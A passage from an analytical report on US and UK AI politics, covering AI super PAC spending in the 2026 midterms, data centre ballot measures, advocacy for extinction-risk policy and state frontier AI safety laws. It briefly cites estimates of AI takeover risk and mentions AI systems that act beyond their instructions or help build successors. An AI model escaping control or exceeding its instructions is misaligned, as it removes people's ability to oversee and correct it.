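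Leading the Future also held back some of its money, finishing the elections with just over $20 million in the bank. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, drew more spending from the two networks than any other candidate. Stan reports that before the Manhattan primary in June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of Stan's figures, possibly because Stan counted allied groups.

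Bores came second to Micah Lasher, even though his side had almost twice as much money. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher had promised to pursue the same regulation. A single primary can't show whether the group's advertisements caused Bores's defeat, since Lasher might have won anyway.

The race may have mattered more for what the industry did next. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, but mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centre boom.

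### Who won in November?

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina race, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, than on any other competitive general election. Published figures for this spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the election.

The network may have lost several races or only this one, depending on what counts as entering a race. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) called South Carolina the only competitive race the network entered. Gage counts three, adding House seats in Montana and North Carolina. But the network spent its North Carolina money on the Republican's primary, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Gage also lists a victory outside the safe seats, by the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz.

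The Democrats Public First backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, where Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, won a seat in Congress. The Republicans it backed mostly lost. Rhett Marques, whom the network had supported with $960,000 in an Alabama primary, lost in a district redrawn to favour his party. Public First also backed Moskowitz's Republican opponent in Florida.

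The candidates' party therefore explains these results much better than the source of their money. Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Public First may have spent its money more wisely, but the results would look much the same if neither network had changed any votes.

White's widely quoted tally has a similar limitation. Of the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election, the side with crypto or AI money lost nine, despite spending $74.7 million on them. But more than $64 million of this was crypto money spent in Ohio to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, so the tally is good evidence that a very large sum can fail but not much evidence about AI money. It also treats crypto and AI groups as a single side. White lists two wins and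 one mixed result for that side, and one of the wins, for a House seat in Colorado, was Public First's.

### What a win rate cannot show

Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to losing candidates.

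A group with no influence could do nearly as well. If it backed 74 certain winners and 18 candidates with even chances, it could expect 83 of the 92 to win, or 90 percent. Judging whether the money helped requires knowing how the same candidates would have done without it.

The groups that want to punish AI's allies also have a record that makes them look effective. Gage credits two of them, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, with defeating 11 of 11 targets, but Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who lost to Brown, is on both lists, so there were 10 candidates. Nine of the 10 were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the national swing. The swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one case is too little evidence to support a general conclusion.

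A win rate can also understate the influence of money. Donors give to safe incumbents partly to gain their gratitude, which could matter when a committee considers a bill. A super PAC also benefits most when the threat of spending is enough. If a senator quietly drops an audit requirement because she fears an $8 million advertising campaign, the super PAC gets its way without spending anything, and its influence doesn't show up in election results. This is why White pays attention to Brown's victory. Crypto groups had claimed credit for removing him in 2024, and much of their leverage in Congress came from fear of a repeat.

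### Data centres on the ballot

Voters opposed the industry much more clearly when they could vote on data centres directly. The side against development won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the vote, counted two industry victories instead of one.

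Some of the new restrictions will be hard to undo. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, according to a news report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

These 41 places are not a fair sample of the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project. But hostility to data centers extends beyond them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told Mills's panel that Democratic and Republican areas had voted similarly on the measures.

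Olson's theory can explain the data centre results, because here the opponents are the small group with a lot at stake. People who live near a proposed site worry about their electricity bills and water, while the benefits of more computing power are spread across the world. These residents know each other, and they have a particular building to stop. A rule on testing frontier models would have no comparable group of supporters, because it would protect everyone a little and most people would never know whether it had. The referendum results show that the AI industry can lose badly, but they are poor evidence that voters would fight for independent audits.

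### Was it an AI election?

Hashim concluded that AI did not seem to have decided how people voted, except in certain local races and ballot measures. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributed the Democratic victories to growing anxiety about AI and technology. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all campaigned on hard-line positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

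The polls seem to support both sides. Gage reports that 56 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told Mills's panel that only 1 percent of voters in his post-election survey named AI as the reason for their vote. In an NBC poll in October, 3 percent had named AI data centres as the country's most important issue.

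These numbers are compatible because the exit poll let people call any number of issues a major factor, while the other two polls asked for a single answer. Reason also describes the exit poll question as being about AI data centres. If so, we can infer very little from the 56 percent about voters' views on loss of control or dangerous weapons.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offered a different argument for a backlash. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "boosters". But the average Republican leaned the same way on data centres, so the figure is evidence of a backlash only if boosters were rarer among the Republicans who kept their seats.

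Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, argued that voters had punished President Trump for praising them. But it also reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It explained this by saying that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have run those advertisements in districts that were harder to win. Nobody has compared similar districts in a way that would settle the question.

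On this evidence Hashim is probably right about most votes. The best version of the backlash claim is milder. Irwin, Hashim and Ford suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that AI touched on things that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the rich. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard something similar from voters. He said they felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done.

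### Did delay help the industry?

Congress passed no law on frontier AI in 2025 or 2026, and the industry grew enormously. Under Callander's model, this should have weakened the industry's opponents, but Hashim thinks their position improved. He expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November. He also predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in early 2027 and will require testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats would still need a few Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. Irwin and colleagues also expect Democrats to divide over AI, since many different kinds of Democrat won.

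The model wrongly assumes that growth brings power. AI's growth brought money, but it also brought data centres, which turned people against the industry in places where people had never thought about AI. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called the buildings "soulless" and said nobody worked in them. On Callander's own list of what makes an industry powerful, AI did well on money but badly on jobs and public sympathy.

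But two years is a short test, and delay could still strengthen the industry through people other than its donors. Callander counts customers and suppliers among an industry's potential votes. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans, or a town that funds its schools with a data centre's taxes, would have reason to oppose a rule that threatened the AI or the revenue. Savers might oppose such a rule too. Irwin and colleagues reported that tech stocks fell after the election because investors feared Democrats would slow the building of data centres. A legislator whose constituents' pensions depend on those shares might hesitate to vote for a strict law.

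Customers had not become a lobby by November 2026. When Buchanan's firm told focus groups that data centres help run GPS and Netflix, some participants said those services already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more.

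## How do advocates build coalitions and win over legislators?

The Americans who voted against data centres in November wanted different things from AI policy. Gage, of the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the people active in AI politics into six factions, four of which want AI restrained. The AI Safety faction fears a catastrophe and wants binding rules on frontier companies. The AI Ethics faction is more concerned with bias and discrimination. AI Populists, who are mostly on the left, object to the power of technology billionaires. MAGA Populists, who belong to President Trump's movement, distrust the same companies and worry about what chatbots do to children. The Tech Right consists of investors and executives who want light regulation. The Pragmatists mostly work on the text of bills.

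These factions use the same words to mean different things. According to Gage, "safety" can mean preventing human extinction, discrimination or harm to children, while the Tech Right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture. The AI Safety faction uses "accountability" to mean testing models, while AI Populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. A senator who promises AI safety and accountability can therefore please all four factions without committing to any bill.

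On September 15, 2026, left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon both attended the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, won loud applause by proposing to ban AI systems "too powerful for humans to control". In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) thought the desire to take on the AI companies was real, but could not see how it would lead to concrete action. The House members who opened the conference had shown how divided Congress was.

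### Why blocking is easier than passing

The populists' biggest joint success was blocking a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. Gage credits an alliance that included Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left and Bannon, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul on the right. The margin exaggerates the alliance's strength, since a vote that lopsided usually means the other side has given up.

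The same alliance might fail to pass a law. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 20 fear a catastrophe, 20 worry about children, 20 want fewer data centres and 40 side with the industry. A bill to override state AI laws would lose by 60 to 40, because each of the first three groups has its own reason to oppose it. A bill to audit frontier models would start with only 20 votes. Its sponsor could add limits on chatbots for children and on data centres, but each addition would also create opponents. Some child-safety groups want companies to check users' ages, which digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation see as an ID checkpoint on the internet. Teachers' unions have funded campaigns against the AI industry's allies, but building unions want the jobs that come from constructing data centres.

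Data centres also need local permission, so a council or a referendum can stop one. Gage cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. A federal safety law, by contrast, has to get past every veto point in Washington. But rejecting a data centre does not change how companies test their models, which they can train elsewhere. Some AI Populists hope that slowing construction will create an opening for broader rules, while others think opposing data centres is the wrong priority.

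The alliance is weakest on the right, where it most needs help from the White House. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* says populist conservatives' proposals are sometimes vague and mostly concern children's access to chatbots or limits on data centres. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, argues that a Republican turn against AI would endanger the party's alliance with technology investors. The group Humans First says it represents Trump's base, but a source quoted in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) said nobody in the group had any access to the White House or influence there.

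Still, people can vote for the same text for different reasons. Some of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, for example, promoted it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. An audit requirement could attract more of the alliance if auditors also checked how models interact with children. It would be harder to build a majority for a ban on superintelligence, which many opponents of data centres have never asked for.

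### Three strategies for uninterested governments

In November 2025, Whittlestone recommended three strategies for periods when governments don't care much about AI safety. One is to raise interest by informing politicians directly, or by informing the public, who may then put pressure on politicians. This assumes that people would care more if they knew more, which she thinks is reasonable up to a point.

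Advocates can also accept the current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risk while serving another goal. She suggests using AI to develop vaccines, which would help against engineered diseases and appeal to politicians who want growth. Governments could also get better at monitoring what AI can do, or prepare for a crisis such as AI-assisted attacks on power stations. She insists that the other benefit must be genuine, and warns advocates not to disguise safety policies as something else.

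Her third strategy is to draft rules that have no chance of passing today, so that they are ready when an incident or a startling new model revives interest. She wants advocates to pursue all three strategies at once, which no single organisation could do.

The British government has since shown how much the second strategy can achieve. It refused to support a ban on superintelligence, but in October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He justified these measures partly by citing the threat of fraud and cyberattacks. He also wanted Britain to be ready for systems that "act beyond their instructions", so a response team created for security reasons might help with loss of control too.

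However, policies adopted for other reasons may not last. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, argues that a recommendation is brittle if the people who adopt it never understood the reason for it, because nobody in government can defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

### The case for talking to more politicians

Segerie made that argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from July 2026. He thinks researchers have already identified many useful safety measures, and that governments don't require them because few officials believe in the danger. He divides a policymaker's progress into four levels:

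- **Level 0:** knows that serious people think there is a big problem
- **Level 1:** is convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe
- **Level 2:** actively pushes for measures against it
- **Level 3:** keeps pushing when this is costly or lonely

By his account, 40 current members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed loss of control or AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He places them at Level 0 or 1 based on those discussions. He places roughly three members at Level 3, including Hawley and Richard Blumenthal because of their testing bill.

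Segerie also writes that the number rose from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubled about every five and a half months. These figures are inconsistent, because doubling that often for nearly three and a half years would multiply the starting number by more than 150. Growing from about five members to 40 takes only three doublings, or roughly one a year. The faster rate may describe a shorter, more recent period. The count also measures only what members talk about, and a member can mention AGI because they are eager to have it.

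Several of his other figures are personal estimates. He thinks most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, and that at least a third of those he has met at international forums are below Level 0. He also cites a search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, in which "takeover" appeared only once. A reader then checked the submissions for the idea instead of the word and found that about 7 percent raised something like loss of control. Segerie added this to the essay, but maintains that fewer than 1 percent discussed extinction or human disempowerment.

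Segerie uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world carries on roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people at each company trying to implement safety measures. He put it at about 7 percent with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. He later revised the 7 percent figure to about 19 percent, which lowers the relative reduction in risk from 84 to 58 percent. Segerie notes that the larger reduction would require a nearly ideal version of the plan.

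These figures are one researcher's judgements about events without precedent, and the revision is a reason not to treat them as firm. They estimate the value of an international agreement, not the chance that more meetings with politicians would bring one about, so a reader could accept the 19 percent figure and still think Segerie's time would be better spent on research.

Segerie wants US AI governance to have at least one advocate for every researcher, instead of one for every 3.6, and he asks funders to stop rejecting projects because others are already doing similar work. He tells readers to discount his argument because his think tank, CeSIA, does the kind of work he recommends, and both changes would probably help it. But independent evidence supports his complaint that industry gets most of the access to officials. He cites Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 97 meetings on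 AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

### Does repetition persuade?

Segerie bases his case for repeated contact partly on research into deep canvassing, in which a campaigner has a long, sympathetic conversation with a voter at the door. He writes that a ten-minute conversation shifts attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and argues that advocates should therefore expect almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff.

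The figure comes from Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020). In three experiments, 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. An effect of 0.08 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. This is small, but the effect lasted at least four months in the first experiment. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), found a considerably larger effect.

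The 2020 study also found that canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect on voters' attitudes to immigration. Conversations changed attitudes when the canvasser also listened without judging and the two people exchanged stories from their own lives. The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on arguments alone. They did not test whether a second or third conversation would have added anything, so they don't show that repetition works.

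Voters with settled views on immigration may also respond differently from legislators who have no settled view on AI. In Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2015), constituents called randomly chosen members of the Michigan legislature about an anti-bullying bill, which made those members about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. But *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments in two state legislatures that found no effect from lobbying.

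Constituents can show a legislator that voters in her district are paying attention, which a lobbyist can't do. The Michigan study, like the New Mexico survey experiment, concerned a particular bill. Given this evidence, advocates should probably spend less time on general briefings and ask constituents to call just before a committee votes.

### ControlAI in Westminster

The most systematic attempt to persuade politicians about extinction risk from AI is by ControlAI, a campaign group that began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. About three staff worked directly on the campaign. By May 5, 2026, it had held more than 160 meetings and 125 politicians had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. Of these politicians, 93 sat in the House of Commons or the House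 of Lords, and 32 in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives a larger figure of 279 lawmakers briefed by March, because it counts lawmakers in several countries.

lgonza reports that about 48.5 percent of politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. If the 160 meetings were all with different politicians of that kind, they would account for about 78 signatures, so a good many of the 125 probably signed without one. Nobody knows how many would have signed after a short email. The politicians who agreed to meet were also presumably more open to the subject than those who didn't.

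ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the group's reputation. It has three parts:

1. Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company chiefs have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
2. Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
3. Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

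Signatories to the statement therefore report that other people are worried about extinction, but do not have to predict it or call for a ban. They mainly ask the government to keep a promise from Labour's 2024 manifesto, which made the statement fairly safe for a Labour MP to sign and useful for an opposition MP who wanted to embarrass the government.

The post compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain and judges it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentary supporters, or 45 a year compared with ControlAI's 94. The writers disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft. The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that began in 2005, is a better guide to what wins a law. About 200,000 people wrote to their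 MPs, more than 100 organisations joined, and 412 MPs signed a motion. The Climate Change Act followed in 2008. ControlAI has matched the pace of recruitment but not the public pressure. Its British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails, which the post credits with five to ten signatures.

Since then the campaign has led to much parliamentary activity but no binding law. In March 2026 MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

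On September 8 Sobel introduced a much stronger measure, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that violators could go to prison, but that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

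Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed the statement, was due to open the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber on November 19. Eleven days later Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the country needed "a new conversation about AI". But the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows him quoting a letter he had just received from the government's own AI Security Institute about AI systems that help build their successors.

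ControlAI may have made it easier for Burnham to speak, but its influence is hard to separate from the institute's, or from that of a year of alarming incidents. Some of its allies needed no persuading. Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks* records that one peer who urged ministers to recognise the threat of extinction in a Lords debate in January 2026 had first spoken about the subject in their twenties.

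The legislators the campaign has reached are also the ones with the least power to write a law. They are backbenchers, who can embarrass a government into acting, but ministers largely decide which bills get parliamentary time. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Should advocates begin with extinction?

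ControlAI's approach comes from Gabriel Alfour, who thinks most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) complains that other AI policy groups act as if they had already explained the danger and now had to persuade people, which makes them care too much about looking respectable. If he is right, advocates who start with milder concerns leave politicians unaware of the main danger.

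Segerie mostly agrees, and gives an example from his own work. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The groups worried that officials would dismiss the submission if it mentioned a risk those officials didn't believe in, so they left out all risks, even cyberattacks. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then sent its own submission. But Segerie accepts that an advocate may sometimes hold back in a first meeting, for instance to win a measure that doesn't depend on understanding catastrophic risk.

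The case for starting with harms other than extinction rests mostly on research about the public. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, struggle to imagine exponential change, and feel powerless in a story where everybody dies. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. The index seems to rank the harms against each other, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act.

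Opponents of talking about extinction also worry that it distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more overall. Advocates can therefore raise both, although people may protest about only one of them.

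Much of this dispute comes from having different audiences in mind. Protesters need an immediate grievance, whereas a legislator can spend half an hour learning about an unfamiliar danger and then sign a statement at little risk. ControlAI's signatures are good evidence that politicians won't laugh at everyone who mentions extinction, but because ControlAI had no comparison group, they don't show that extinction is the best place to start.

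It could have made such a comparison by opening a random half of its 160 meetings with extinction and the other half with cyberattacks. That would have given it about a four in five chance of detecting a gap of 22 percentage points in the signing rate. It could easily have missed a smaller gap, but even that result would be better evidence than the anecdotes both sides now rely on.

### Alarm without a proposal

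Persuading politicians that AI is extremely powerful can make them want it more. In *On Pessimization*, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term for efforts that backfire in this way, bringing about the opposite of what people intended. In Segerie's summary, Ngo warns that if advocates raise alarm without offering concrete proposals, people respond by racing to build AI and starting new AI companies. OpenAI is the standard example, because its founders started it out of worry about the dangers of AI and it then sped up the race.

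Segerie replies that advocates now have plenty of specific requests, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice and the new state laws. This answers part of the objection. If advocates frighten a minister without proposing a policy, she may well decide to fund a national AI champion, and a draft bill gives her another option.

But a proposal also has to take account of the politician's fears. A politician who fears that China will build superintelligence first may see a domestic ban as surrender, however carefully ControlAI has drafted it. They might still accept compulsory testing or stronger security at AI companies, because neither requires the country to stop development. Sobel's bill tries to address this fear by also requiring the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the domestic ban would not depend on other countries agreeing.

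## How did California, New York and Illinois pass AI safety laws?

Three American states adopted binding rules for frontier AI while Congress left its bills in committee and British MPs signed statements. Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws are milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The table draws mainly on CSIS's comparison.

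| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, providers of computing power, auditors | Developers | Developers | Developers, auditors |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Required every year | Company discloses whether it used one | Company discloses whether it used one | Required every year from 2028 |
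| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, and the state's attorney general could have sued if it failed. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to check their customers' identities.

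Elon Musk supported the bill, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reports that eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom about the harm the bill might do to California's "innovation economy". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill ill-informed.

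Senator Scott Wiener made large concessions before the final votes. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and perjury charges for false safety statements. He also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused any harm. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. OpenAI still opposed the bill.

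People still disagree about how strict SB 1047 was. The AI Now Institute describes it as baseline paperwork for a very narrow class of models, while experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome. Both are partly right. The EU's strictest duties begin at a tenth of SB 1047's computing threshold, so they cover more models, but European legislators never considered requiring shutdown powers or imposing duties on computing providers.

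Besides asking for better evidence, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules didn't depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

### From liability to transparency

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three leaders, had publicly opposed the bill. The report still recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate their models, and that the law protect employees who report dangers.

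Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. It dropped the duty of reasonable care and required developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger. A company can break SB 53 by ignoring its own framework or concealing an incident. If it does everything it promised and its model still causes a disaster, victims will have to rely on other laws.

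SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserved its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This answered the complaint that safety rules would put start-ups out of business, and it left very few companies with reason to object. According to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which CSIS uses, only three models had passed the computing threshold by May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use.

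If ignoring small developers was dangerous, as Newsom argued when he objected to SB 1047 in 2024, SB 53's revenue threshold made the problem worse. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to tell the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators removed this too. Newsom may still have been consistent, since a narrow scope does less harm in a law that only requires companies to disclose information. It seems more likely that he had cared about the burden on the industry all along. When he signed SB 53, he praised it for protecting communities while letting the AI industry thrive.

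Several companies also softened their positions. Anthropic, which had been hesitant about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. After he signed, OpenAI welcomed the law as a step towards harmony with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained critical, so the industry was by then openly divided.

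### New York moves towards California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Early versions from its sponsors, Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, were considerably stronger, requiring outside evaluation and protecting whistleblowers. The bill also covered some cheap models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January whose makers reportedly spent only about $6 million on it.

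In New York a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year. Hochul used this custom to bring the RAISE Act close to SB 53. The final version has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and it omits the earlier references to distilled models and the ban on releasing high-risk models. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. Hochul said the law built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind.

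CSIS suggests that SB 53 produced a "lock-in effect". Once California had a law that the industry could accept, legislators in New York and Massachusetts quickly revised their own bills to be more like it. This resembles Dean Ball's worry that early choices narrow later ones, but here the early law was weak and made the next one weaker.

### Did the sceptics change their minds?

We would expect sceptics to have become willing to accept costly duties if they had come to believe the danger was serious, but to have accepted only duties that companies already met, and resisted the rest, if they gave way only because the bills had become harmless.

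SB 53 mostly fits the second explanation. The leading developers had already promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring them added little burden. Outside evaluation would have been a greater burden, and legislators dropped the clause requiring it, although Newsom's own experts had recommended it in June 2025. If the experts' report had been enough to persuade legislators, they would probably have kept that clause.

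There are some signs of persuasion, such as Ball's change of mind after he saw o1-preview. SB 53 was also the first of these state bills to list loss of control as a catastrophic risk, and New York added it to the RAISE Act while removing other parts of the bill. Both states also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic incident from 100 to 50. But a broad definition of catastrophe is easy to accept when the main duty it triggers is writing a document.

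A law that turns a voluntary promise into a duty can be worth having even if nobody had to change their mind to pass it. A company that abandons its safety framework under commercial pressure now has to answer to the state, and the laws also cover developers that never made the promise. But repeating the SB 53 campaign may not win stricter rules, because by the end its sponsor had little of SB 1047 left to defend.

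### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois is the best evidence that the laws could grow stronger. SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 1047 had included this requirement, but both California and New York had declined to impose it. The auditors must write a report identifying any failure to comply, and can face penalties if they don't. CSIS worries that this will discourage independent researchers, who already have little money, from doing audits.

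The Illinois law is weak evidence that the people who opposed SB 1047 changed their minds. A different governor and legislature passed it, and none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so Pritzker had less reason than Newsom to fear driving them away. He also signed it three months after Anthropic withheld Mythos, when the danger was much easier to explain. And the Illinois auditor only checks a company against standards that the company wrote itself.

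Disclosure seems at least to have made auditing easier to ask for. An auditor needs a document to check a company against. Once California and New York had required those documents, an Illinois legislator could propose making sure that companies were telling the truth, which is awkward for a company to oppose. SB 1047, by contrast, would have imposed the framework, the audit, the shutdown requirement and new liability all at once.

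Other states have also moved towards outside checks. According to CSIS, Virginia and Connecticut recently passed laws on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI developers. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reports that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that Hochul wants to build on the RAISE Act. Trahan is promoting her own bill, so she has reason to describe the states as gaining momentum, but these developments still count against the idea that SB 53 set a permanent limit on what states would require.

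The sponsors of the three laws do not think the laws are enough. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) asked AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", an agreement, verifiable by third parties, to coordinate the speed of development. Wiener signed the statement, as did the Illinois sponsors, Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe if companies kept racing ahead of safety research.

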